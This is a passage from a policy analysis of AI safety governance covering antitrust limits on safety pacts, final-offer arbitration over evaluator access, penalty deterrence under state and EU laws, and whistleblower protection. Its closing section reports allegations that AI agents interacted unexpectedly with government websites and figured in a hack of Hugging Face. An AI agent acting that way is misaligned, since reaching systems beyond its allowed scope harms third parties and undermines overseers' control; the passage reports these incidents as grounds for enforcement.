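Competitors who agree on safety terms also risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. In the first section's example, firms A and B would both gain by agreeing to test for a month. But agreeing to release their products a month later resembles a cartel, because customers wait longer and neither firm fears losing them to the other.

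American courts don't accept safety as a general excuse for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association rule against competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts do allow many joint technical standards after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. The antitrust risk is therefore lowest when companies share research on how to test models. It is higher when they agree on a minimum testing period, and highest when they agree on release dates or refuse to deal with a rival that won't join.

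The suspicion is sometimes justified, because rivals can agree to keep safety low. In 1969 the US government sued the major carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, and fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers would be making a similar deal if they agreed not to give outside testers more than 30 days, or not to advertise doing so, whereas an agreement to give testers at least 30 days would only set a minimum.

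Government encouragement gives companies little protection from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The same reasoning would apply to the Accord, which no statute backs. The risk is small while each signatory writes its own internal standards, but it would grow if they agreed on a common text. Anthropic's work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for weaknesses in safeguards seems safer, since each company can still decide how to respond to a given score. It would become riskier if they also agreed on the score at which they would all withdraw a model.

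EU law is similar. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that companies remain liable when a state merely encourages anticompetitive conduct, and escape liability only when the law leaves them no choice. The EU code reduces the risk because independent experts wrote it and each company signs separately. The AI Office chairs the task force where signatories discuss how to apply the code. This makes the discussion less likely to drift to prices or launch dates, but doesn't make the companies immune from liability.

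Official approval can do more to protect companies from antitrust claims if a statute gives it legal effect. In Australia, companies can ask the competition regulator to authorise an agreement in advance, and it may do so if the public benefit outweighs the harm. In the United States, the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must find that a less restrictive one could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A president could try to use it for AI safety, but it is meant for threats to national defence or preparedness, and opponents might challenge its use for routine testing terms.

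Congress could write a narrower protection for an AI code, one that covers only listed subjects, such as testing periods, security for model weights and incident reporting, and excludes prices, customers and release dates. Officials would attend the meetings and publish the agreed text, and outsiders could object before approval. The protection would lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it. The terms would have to be minimums that any company could exceed.

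The regulator can reduce the antitrust risk more simply by turning the agreed measures into a binding rule. Each developer then follows the law rather than an agreement with its rivals, so a plaintiff has much weaker grounds to sue. Companies may also lobby together for such a rule, because American antitrust law generally exempts joint requests to government.

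## Compulsory arbitration when firms refuse the terms

A code sets the same terms for a whole industry, but some terms depend on the company, such as how many days outside evaluators spend with a model before release and who pays for the computing power the evaluators use. If a developer and its evaluators can't agree on these, the law can provide for compulsory arbitration, in which either side can take the dispute to a third party whose decision binds both. Governments already use compulsory arbitration, or keep it in reserve, for disputes over telephone networks, medical bills and payments to news publishers.

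Nobody appears to have published a proposal to settle AI safety terms by compulsory arbitration. The nearest design is from Ball (2025), who proposed opt-in private certification, much like that in California's SB 813, that would protect certified developers from some lawsuits. That scheme has no arbitrator, and a developer that dislikes the terms can stay out. Any assessment of compulsory arbitration for AI therefore relies on an analogy with other industries, which fits some safety terms better than others.

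### From designation to appeal

Suppose Congress gives licensed evaluators a right to bargain with frontier developers over access to their models. On 1 March the Commerce Department designates the large laboratory from the earlier examples, which brings it under the law. Designation should follow published criteria, such as the FRONTIER Act's size thresholds, because an official who is free to choose may never designate anyone.

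On 15 March an evaluator asks the laboratory for 45 days of access to each new model. The request starts a duty to bargain in good faith. The laboratory doesn't have to agree, but it must meet the evaluator, give reasons for its answers and hand over the facts needed to judge the request, such as its release schedule. The bargaining period ends after 60 days, on 14 May, and either side then has ten days to refer the dispute to an arbitrator. If one does so on 24 May, both sides file their offers by 3 June and the arbitrator decides by 3 July.

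The process takes 110 days, and a laboratory may release a new model in that time. The arbitrator should therefore set terms for all the laboratory's models over the next two years. The law also needs interim rules, because a laboratory that could release models without giving any access during the case would gain from every week of delay. The statute might give evaluators 20 days of access on interim terms.

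Firms must also not benefit from refusing to take part. The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* requires the regulator to make an order even if only one side has submitted an offer by the deadline. Under the same rule, a laboratory that ignored the process would have to give the evaluator the 45 days it requested. Voluntary schemes have no equivalent rule for firms that refuse to take part.

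The arbitrator's decision should be an order that either side can ask a court to enforce. Courts should hear appeals only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, an error of law or a decision outside the arbitrator's powers, and the terms should stay in force during an appeal. If judges could rehear the whole dispute, a developer with a large legal budget would use arbitration to prepare for court.

### Three ways to decide a dispute

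In ordinary arbitration, the arbitrator may order any terms that seem fair, including something between the two offers. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer without changing it. In a determination, a public body sets the terms, usually within rules it has to follow, and may order something neither side wanted.

If the laboratory offers 20 days of testing and the evaluators ask for 40, an ordinary arbitrator can order 30. A final-offer arbitrator must order 20 or 40. A regulator making a determination could order 50 if the model was unusually good at hacking. Laws can combine these methods, as Britain's does by having a regulator choose between final offers.

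In ordinary arbitration, each side has a reason to make an extreme offer if it expects the arbitrator to split the difference. If the evaluators ask for 40 days, the laboratory can offer 2 instead of 20 and lower the midpoint from 30 to 21. The evaluators can likewise raise it by asking for 80. Final-offer arbitration discourages this because the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, and an extreme one is likely to lose.

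### What the two sides would offer

Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, calculated how strong the discouragement is. Let *x* be the number of days the arbitrator privately thinks fair. Neither side knows *x*, but both know its probability distribution, which has median *m* and density *f*. *F* gives the chance that *x* falls below any given number.

The developer offers *a* days and the evaluators ask for *b*, which is larger. The arbitrator picks whichever offer is nearer to *x*, so the developer wins if *x* falls below the midpoint *s* = (*a* + *b*)/2. The expected result is:

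*a* × *F*(*s*) + *b* × (1 − *F*(*s*))

The developer chooses *a* to minimize the expected award, and setting the derivative to zero gives *F*(*s*) = (*b* − *a*) × *f*(*s*)/2. The evaluators choose *b* to maximize it, which gives 1 − *F*(*s*) = (*b* − *a*) × *f*(*s*)/2. The right-hand sides are the same, so *F*(*s*) must equal one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median *m*, and the gap between them is 1/*f*(*m*).

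Suppose arbitrators' views on how many days of access evaluators should get follow a normal distribution with a median of 30 and a standard deviation of 8. The density at the median is 1/(8 × √(2π)), or about 0.05. The gap between the two sides' proposals is the reciprocal of that density, about 20 days, so the developer offers 20 days and the evaluators ask for 40.

Neither side can do better by changing its own offer. If the evaluators asked for 41 days, they would gain one day in the half of cases they win, or 0.5 days on average. But the midpoint between the offers would rise by half a day, which would cut their chance of winning by about 2.5 percentage points. They get 20 fewer days when they lose, so the lower chance of winning would take away the 0.5 days they gained.

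| Standard deviation of arbitrators' views | Developer's offer | Evaluators' offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 27.5 days | 32.5 days |
| 4 days | 25 days | 35 days |
| 8 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| 12 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The threat of losing therefore stops the two sides from asking for 2 days or 80, but it doesn't bring them together, which early supporters of the method had hoped it would. The less predictable the arbitrator, the further apart their offers stay. With a standard deviation of 8 days, the award is always about 20 or 40 days, although the typical arbitrator thinks 30 is right. Under ordinary arbitration with honest offers, about two thirds of awards would fall between 22 and 38 days.

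The calculation assumes that both sides care only about the average result, know the same distribution and bid on a single number, and that their offers do not influence the arbitrator's own view. It also assumes that arbitrators pick the offer nearer their own view, which has some support. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1984) gave practising arbitrators 25 hypothetical cases, and their decisions fitted this assumption well.

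The assumption that each side cares only about the average result is less realistic. A laboratory with a launch date to meet may fear a 40-day result more than it values a 20-day one. If it raises its offer to 24 days while the evaluators stay at 40, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 60 percent, and the expected result increases only from 30 days to 30.4. Farber shows more generally that the more risk-averse side makes the more reasonable offer and is more likely to win, but tends to get worse terms in a negotiated deal.

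Uncertainty also encourages settlement. If each side would give up 3 days to avoid an even gamble between 20 and 40 days, any deal between 27 and 33 days suits both. Publishing past decisions would make arbitrators more predictable and bring the offers closer together, but it would give the sides less reason to settle.

The formula can fail if arbitrators fall into two camps. If half favour 15 days and half favour 45, the density near the median is close to zero and the formula gives an absurdly large gap. Either side could then do much better by moving towards the middle. Arbitrators could easily be split this way in AI, where many qualified people have worked for a developer or campaigned for stricter rules.

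Research also gives reasons for caution about final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer. Samuelson (1991) modelled disputes in which each side has private information and concluded that final-offer results respond only crudely to the merits, though the process should be cheaper. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, studied public-sector wage disputes in New Jersey and found that ordinary arbitration performed better overall. It gave the arbitrator less of the parties' information, but the arbitrator's freedom to choose the award more than made up for that. A somewhat wrong wage award can be corrected in the next contract, but it may be impossible to recall a dangerous model released after too short a test.

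### How four schemes have performed

| Scheme | Who decides | What the decision can contain | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's News Media Bargaining Code (2021) | Independent panel | One side's offer, with a public-interest exception | No arbitration; over 30 deals in the first year |
| UK digital markets law (2024) | Competition regulator | One side's offer, on payment only | None |
| US Telecommunications Act (1996) | State regulators | A ruling on each open issue, within federal rules | Regular use since 1996 |
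| US No Surprises Act (2020) | Private arbitrators certified by the government | One side's offer | About 1.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025 |

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which took effect on 3 March 2021, shows that the threat of compulsory arbitration can lead firms to make deals before it is used. If the Treasurer designates a platform, it must bargain with news businesses, then enter mediation, and finally accept a panel's choice between final offers. According to the Australian Treasury's *Release of News Media Bargaining Code Review* (2022), Google and Meta made more than 30 agreements with news businesses in the first year, and would have been highly unlikely to do so without the code.

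But the Treasurer had not designated either company, and publishers left without a deal had no way to start arbitration themselves. Mumbrella's *News Bargaining Code is for fair remuneration, not for redistribution of resources* reports that The Conversation, a news site, asked the Treasurer to designate Meta for failing to negotiate with the site and with the public broadcaster SBS.

The threat also weakened over time, because a platform could escape the code by removing news. Meta blocked news on Facebook in Australia for about a week in 2021 and declined to renew its deals in 2024. In August 2026 Parliament passed a different scheme, the News Bargaining Incentive. Whether or not it carries news, a large platform now pays 2.5 percent of its Australian advertising revenue unless it has deals with at least eight news businesses (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an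 Australian news law*). The government estimates that the scheme would raise A$200–250 million a year from fair deals, or A$350–400 million if platforms pay the charge instead (ChannelNews, *Australia Passes New Law To Make Tech Giants Pay For News*). By those estimates, refusing to deal would cost the platforms between 1.4 and 2 times as much as dealing.

An AI developer could likewise try to avoid arbitration by withdrawing a model from the market. Congress could prevent this for American laboratories by applying the duty to bargain to training a model as well as selling it, but a foreign laboratory could still leave. A charge like Australia's would be harder to apply to AI, because a rich laboratory might prefer to pay it rather than test, and the money would not make its model any safer.

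The British law has the opposite problem, since so many steps come before arbitration that nobody has reached it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must first require a powerful technology company to trade on fair and reasonable terms, find that the company broke the requirement, and issue an enforcement order. The company must then break that order by failing to agree on payment, and the CMA must conclude that its other powers would not solve the problem in a reasonable time. The CMA can ask for final offers only after all these steps, and it has six months to choose one. The CMA's *Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* says the agency intends to use the power only if earlier steps have failed.

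Even the first step is some way off for news publishers. In January 2026 the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* that it would wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for their content. In June it ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI features in search, which should strengthen their position in negotiations, according to Mann's *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out* (2026). The order contains no payment mechanism, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *The Tiger Awakes*.

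A long series of warnings is reasonable when the worst result of delay is that a publisher is underpaid for another year, but a frontier developer could release several models in that time. The law also limits final offers to payment terms, so an identical power for AI could not settle how many days evaluators get to test a model.

The American telephone law moved faster because either side could start the process. A new company that wanted to connect to an established company's local network, or rent parts of it, sent that company a request. Between 135 and 160 days later, either company could ask the state regulator to arbitrate, and the regulator had to settle every open issue within nine months of the original request. If a state refused to act, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over. This arbitration was closer to a determination, because a public body decided each issue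 under federal rules and could reject both sides' positions.

Later entrants could also avoid a dispute of their own by adopting an agreement that a regulator had already approved. By the FCC's count, the new companies' share of local lines rose from about 4 percent at the end of 1999 to about 18 percent at the end of 2004. Many of those lines ran over rented parts of the old networks, so the growth owes as much to the federal pricing rules as to the arbitration.

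Regulators sometimes missed the deadlines. In 2001, the FCC took over disputes between Verizon and three competitors in Virginia after the state regulator declined to apply the federal law. FCC staff settled most of the terms in July 2002 but did not rule on prices until August 2003.

The No Surprises Act is the largest test of final-offer arbitration. It protects American patients from many unexpected bills and leaves the insurer and the doctor or hospital to settle the price. If negotiation fails, either side can ask a private arbitrator to choose between their two offers. Hoadley, Watts and colleagues report in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* that federal officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year. Figures in the *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs the scheme, add up to almost 2.6 million disputes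 for 2025, about 150 times the forecast.

The arbitrators have mostly caught up. They made 62 percent of their decisions within the target of 30 business days in the second half of 2025, up from 37 percent in the first half. But the other side challenged the eligibility of 42 percent of the disputes filed in the second half, and arbitrators found 19 percent ineligible. Arbitrators and parties were therefore spending time on eligibility before anyone discussed the merits. Seventeen percent of decisions went by default because one side failed to submit an offer or pay its fees.

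Doctors and hospitals won about 85 percent of decisions. In Farber's model each side wins half the time, so at least one of its assumptions fails here. Insurers often offered the official benchmark, which is based on their own median contract rates. The winning offer was above that benchmark in 87 percent of decisions. Insurers may have misjudged which offers the arbitrators would choose. Doctors and hospitals also choose which disputes to file, and presumably file the strong ones.

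Arbitration rules also matter. Hoadley and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which the insurer Anthem says providers won only 45 percent of cases in Virginia's own arbitration system. That system handled 252 cases in a year, while the federal one received more than 34,000 from Virginia. Anthem attributes the difference to the state's clearer limits and guidance, though it has an interest in that explanation.

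Congress also left enforcement unclear. Almost every court to consider the question has held that doctors cannot sue an insurer to enforce an award. Doctors have to complain to the agency instead, which had received nearly 1,600 complaints about late payment by September 2024.

AI would produce few disputes, because there are few frontier developers and few evaluators. Doctors and insurers can learn from a million past decisions what arbitrators think is fair, but an AI arbitrator might decide two cases a year. The parties would then have little to learn from, and their offers would stay far apart, as in the lower rows of the table of offers.

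### Which AI terms an arbitrator could settle

An arbitrator needs a standard to compare the offers with, and rough standards already exist for several terms of outside evaluation. The offers here are invented.

| Term | Laboratory's offer | Evaluators' offer | Possible yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access time | 20 days | 40 days | The window of up to 30 days in the June 2026 executive order |
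| Confidentiality | Evaluators delete all records after 30 days | Evaluators keep them for 5 years | State laws that make developers keep unredacted frameworks for 5 years |
| Computing costs | Evaluators pay half | Laboratory pays everything | State registration schemes paid for by the covered companies |
| Report format | Two-page summary | Results of every test | Model reports under the EU's code |

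On all four, an arbitrator who chose the wrong offer would do limited damage, and the two sides know more about the practical problems than a legislator does. The laboratory knows what a delay costs, and the evaluators know how long a proper hacking test takes.

The law would have to say whether the arbitrator chooses one side's whole package or decides each term separately. If the arbitrator chooses a package, the laboratory could combine a generous 38 days with a right to veto anything the evaluators publish, and the arbitrator might accept the veto to get the days. Deciding each term separately, as American state regulators did for telephone networks, prevents this but makes trades harder. For example, the laboratory might have given 10 more days in return for stricter confidentiality. Separate decisions still seem safer, because the two sides can agree on any trade before the arbitrator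 rules.

Arbitration is much less suited to setting an acceptable level of public risk. Suppose the laboratory argues that a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a disaster is tolerable, and the evaluators argue for 1 in 10,000. An arbitrator who split the difference would allow about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the evaluators' figure. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the expected loss would be about $500 million a year, and nearly all of it would fall on people who are not party to the arbitration. Final-offer arbitration would avoid the midpoint, but the arbitrator might choose the laboratory's figure of 1 in 100.

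Under compulsory arbitration, a laboratory and an evaluator could settle on a level of risk that suits both of them but that the public would reject. A fair arbitrator wouldn't prevent this, because most disputes will probably be settled before a ruling. By contrast, a settlement between a publisher and a platform is usually good enough, since the people most affected negotiated it.

Making a public body such as CAISI the bargaining partner would help, because it answers to voters, at least indirectly. A public-interest exception would also help. Australia's code lets the panel adjust the more reasonable offer if both would be highly likely to cause serious harm to news coverage or consumers. An arbitrator in AI disputes with a similar power would have to judge whether both offers were unsafe, and it makes more sense to give that judgement to a regulator with its own testers.

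### A legal minimum with arbitration above it

Supporters of arbitration have a good reply, which is that the statute would set a safety floor that no settlement or award could go below, and the two sides would bargain only over terms above it. The floor might include 25 days of access, a version of the model without its safeguards, and a stated level of security for model weights. It should also bar any confidentiality term that stops evaluators from warning officials about an imminent danger.

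With the same arbitrators as before, the developer in the model would like to offer 20 days of access, but a 25-day floor makes it offer 25. The evaluators' best reply is to ask for about 40.5 days. The arbitrator chooses the developer's offer about 64 percent of the time, and the average result is about 30.7 days. A safety rule should raise the worst result, and the floor raises it from 20 days to 25 while hardly changing the average.

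Arbitrators may start to treat the legal minimum as the normal amount. If the floor lowered their median view from 30 days to 25, the average result would fall to about 27.7 days, below the average with no floor. The statute could reduce this risk by telling arbitrators to start from what a competent test of the particular model requires.

With five to ten developers, a regulator could probably set whatever terms the legislature's minimum requirements leave open, and this would avoid arguments over who counts as an independent arbitrator. Arbitration is more useful where a single rule would fit badly. A fixed forty-day period, for example, may be too long for a minor update and too short for a model with a new kind of ability, and the two sides are likely to know which they are dealing with. A reasonable division would leave the number of days, costs and formats to final-offer arbitration,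 and the regulator would set every term that affects how much danger the public faces.

The telephone law worked roughly this way, with state arbitration on top of federal minimum rules, and the federal rules were vulnerable to court challenges. The FCC issued its pricing rules in August 1996, a federal appeals court suspended them that October, and the Supreme Court did not finally uphold the pricing method until 2002. State regulators had to keep deciding cases in the meantime because the statute set their deadlines. An AI law should therefore also put its most important minimums in the statute, where a challenge to an agency's rule could not suspend them.

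## Detecting breaches and making penalties count

As in the example of firms A and B, a penalty deters a firm that cares only about money when the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover and punish a breach, exceeds the gain from it. The economist Gary Becker set out this condition in 1968, and we can use it to judge the fines in actual laws.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue and would gain $300 million by skipping a required month of testing and releasing its model sooner. If the chance of detection is one in five, the penalty must exceed $1.5 billion ($300 million ÷ 0.2), or 7.5 percent of yearly revenue, to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average.

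That figure also depends on how late the fine arrives and how much business the firm would lose. If the fine arrives three years after the breach and the firm discounts future costs by 15 percent a year, the fine must exceed about $2.3 billion. If news of the breach would also cost the firm $400 million in lost business, a fine of $1.1 billion is enough. Better detection makes the most difference, since raising the chance of detection to one in two cuts the required fine from $1.5 billion to $600 million.

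### The legal maximums

The table applies each law's maximum penalty to the example firm, for one breach lasting a year. The California amounts come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York amounts from New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Illinois amounts from the Illinois General Assembly text, and the EU amounts from the European Commission's *Article 101*. The figures for the two federal bills come from the FRONTIER Act summary by Rep. Trahan's office and the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act.

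| Law | Status | Maximum for an ordinary breach | Most the example firm would pay | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted; in effect from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; in effect from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million | Impossible |
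| AI Act (EU) | In force | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 50 percent |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million | 82 percent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $2 million per day | $730 million | 41 percent |

Under the three state laws, the example firm would profit from skipping the test even if the attorney general were certain to sue, because it would pay $1 million and keep $299 million. An attorney general could count several violations, since a missed test may break the firm's safety framework and a report that describes the test as complete would be false. But for the penalties to exceed the gain, California would have to prove more than 300 violations, and New York or Illinois would have to prove 101.

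California and New York lowered their caps before their laws took effect. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a cut in SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its caps from $10 million and $30 million. The higher caps would not have deterred the example firm either. The cuts matter more for a developer with revenue just over $500 million, because a $10 million fine is 2 percent of that.

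The civil penalties in these provisions apply only to large frontier developers. The start-up from the earlier examples must report critical safety incidents in all three states, but if it hides one, none of the three laws lets the attorney general fine it. California could try using its general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices and carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Legislators could extend the existing penalties to every developer that has a duty under these laws and scale them to the developer's size.

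New York and Illinois add a penalty of $1,000 for each day a large developer fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. New York can also collect any unpaid share of the scheme's costs (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). A year's delay would cost $365,000, which the example firm earns in about ten minutes. The public list of registered companies makes a failure to file easy to detect, but the fine is so small that a developer opposed to registering could pay it instead.

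The FRONTIER Act row assumes that a skipped test counts as a breach on every day until the firm runs it, and Congress should state this rule in the law. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require testing, so its row shows how large the ordinary fines could grow for a different breach, such as going a year without a working way to shut a system down.

### Fixed caps, daily fines and shares of turnover

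A fixed cap does not rise with the size of the firm or the length of the breach. Once the example firm has skipped its test, the cap gives it no reason to run the test late, because another month of non-compliance adds nothing to the penalty unless the state can prove a new violation.

A daily fine gives the firm a reason to stop the breach. It also makes slow detection less of a problem, because the total grows while the breach goes undetected. But a fixed daily fine doesn't account for the firm's size. A year of fines at $1 million a day is under 2 percent of the example firm's annual revenue, but 61 percent for a developer with revenue of $600 million.

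A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the firm. The EU's percentage overtakes the €15 million minimum once turnover passes €500 million. Larger firms also tend to gain more by cutting corners, so under a percentage fine the gain from a breach and the expected fine, the two sides of Becker's condition, grow roughly in proportion. If skipping the test gains a firm 1.5 percent of its turnover, a 3 percent fine deters it when the chance of detection is above one half, whether its turnover is $2 billion or $200 billion.

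The EU bases the percentage on turnover in the preceding financial year, which in competition cases means the year before the Commission's decision. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way, a firm whose revenue triples to $60 billion while the case runs would face a maximum of $1.8 billion, enough to deter it even with a one in five chance of being caught. Turnover is a poor basis for fining a laboratory with rich investors and few customers. The start-up earns $10 million a year, so its maximum would be €15 million, around 1 percent of its annual AI spending.

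Combining the two methods would cover more cases. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets the Commission charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it ignores certain orders. For the example firm, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day.

A maximum fine is also a poor guide to what a court will actually impose. SB 53 ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and EU fines must be proportionate. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate instead sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. A minimum stops a lenient judge from reducing the penalty to a token amount, but this one would cost a start-up with $10 million in yearly revenue that entire sum in ten days, even for a minor breach. The AI Kill Switch Act handles minor breaches better, because it forgives trivial or technical ones that a company corrects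 within 30 days.

Both federal bills set much higher fines for breaking an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $10 million per violation per day and make wilful violations a crime, while the AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $20 million a day. Detection is nearly certain, since anyone can check whether a hosted model still responds, so the fine only has to exceed what the firm earns each day by leaving the model on. The example firm takes in about $55 million a day from all its products, so a flagship model might earn more than $20 million a day. Criminal liability matters in that case, because executives could face prison even if the company can pay the fine out of revenue.

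### How breaches come to light

Employees are the people most likely to know that a company skipped a test. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, 7 percent.

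SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

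Suppose a safety engineer tells the attorney general that her employer skipped a promised test, and the company fires her two months later. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask a judge for a temporary order protecting her job, and that order stays in force during any appeal. The company may also have to pay her legal fees.

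The protection is strong for the few people it covers. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although outside firms do some of the testing. The section doesn't cover a sales engineer who notices a danger either. California's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. The section also doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

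Illinois copies the ban on retaliation and the anonymous channel, and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. It leaves out the shifted burden of proof, the temporary order and the lawyers' fees, so a fired engineer would have to seek them under the state's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so workers there also depend on general law. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been in a House committee since May 2025, but the committee has not met to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

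None of these laws pays whistleblowers. The SEC pays them between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects when those exceed $1 million. Such rewards seem to encourage reporting. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees revealed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. But the size of a reward like the SEC's depends on the size of the penalty. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty is $300,000, while an engineer at a leading laboratory may stand to lose shares worth millions. Ten percent of the EU's maximum for the example firm would be $60 million.

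Compliance audits should find many breaches that nobody reports. From 2028 the Illinois auditor must describe every material deviation it finds, which will give the attorney general a list of possible violations, except for anything the developer redacts. But yearly audits are slow, so if a company skips a test in February 2028, the omission might not appear in a report until 2029, when the model may be obsolete.

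Regulators can also investigate developers directly. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and a company that refuses or gives misleading answers faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks a safety duty. SB 53 gives California officials reports but no power to inspect developers, so the attorney general has to use general investigative powers such as subpoenas. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security subpoena witnesses and documents, and check on site whether a company had obeyed an order.

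There is good evidence from workplace safety that inspections change behaviour. California's safety agency chooses some workplaces for inspection at random, and in 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared them with similar, eligible workplaces it did not choose. Injuries fell by about 9 percent after an inspection, with no detectable loss of jobs. The effect on AI developers could be smaller, because a weak test of a model is harder for an inspector to see than a missing guard rail.

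Incident reports depend on the company's willingness to send them. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost contracts, and hiding it risks a fine of at most $1 million, the fine does little to encourage honesty. Regulators can make reporting less damaging to the company as well as increase the penalty for hiding incidents. Since the 1970s, American aviation officials have waived penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The AI Kill Switch Act moves in this direction by making voluntary disclosure a factor in setting the fine.

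Outside researchers can test public models and compare what companies publish with what they do, but cannot see whether an internal test took place. A developer can also close the account of a researcher who probes its model in ways its terms forbid, so a law protecting good-faith testing would help.

Several weak detection methods can add up to a strong one. Suppose an audit has a 30 percent chance of catching the skipped test, a whistleblower 20 percent and outside researchers 10 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is about 50 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). The fine needed to deter the example firm then falls from $1.5 billion to about $605 million, almost exactly the EU's maximum. The three are probably not fully independent, since a company that hides a skipped test well will hide it from everyone.

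### Enforcement so far

Since the Commission gained its power to fine developers in August, the AI Office has sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler. No fine appears to have followed, and one would be surprising this early, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years, from December 2023 to December 2025, to fine the social network X €120 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine on a developer.

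In February, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach of California's SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 over the release. A judge would have had to interpret an ambiguous document that OpenAI wrote, and the $1 million penalty might not have covered the state's costs.

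The hack of Hugging Face drew a stronger response. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with SEC and Census Bureau websites (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

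On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit calls the company's conduct a public nuisance and relies on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The Associated Press account of the complaint does not mention SB 53.

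General law lets him seek much more than SB 53's $1 million. A court can order specific safeguards, and penalties for deceptive practices can add up when a court counts each misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Making a firm give up its profits is a weak deterrent on its own. If the example firm has to hand back its $300 million gain one time in five, it still expects to keep $240 million, so it needs to face a penalty as well.

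The case is also harder to win than one over a missing report. Bonta has to show that the danger was legally a nuisance and that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI replies that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, and points to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July. Bonta concedes in the complaint that the extent of any violations is unknown, which he blames on OpenAI's lack of transparency. If he is right, a year of SB 53 disclosures did not give the state's lawyers enough information to judge the company.

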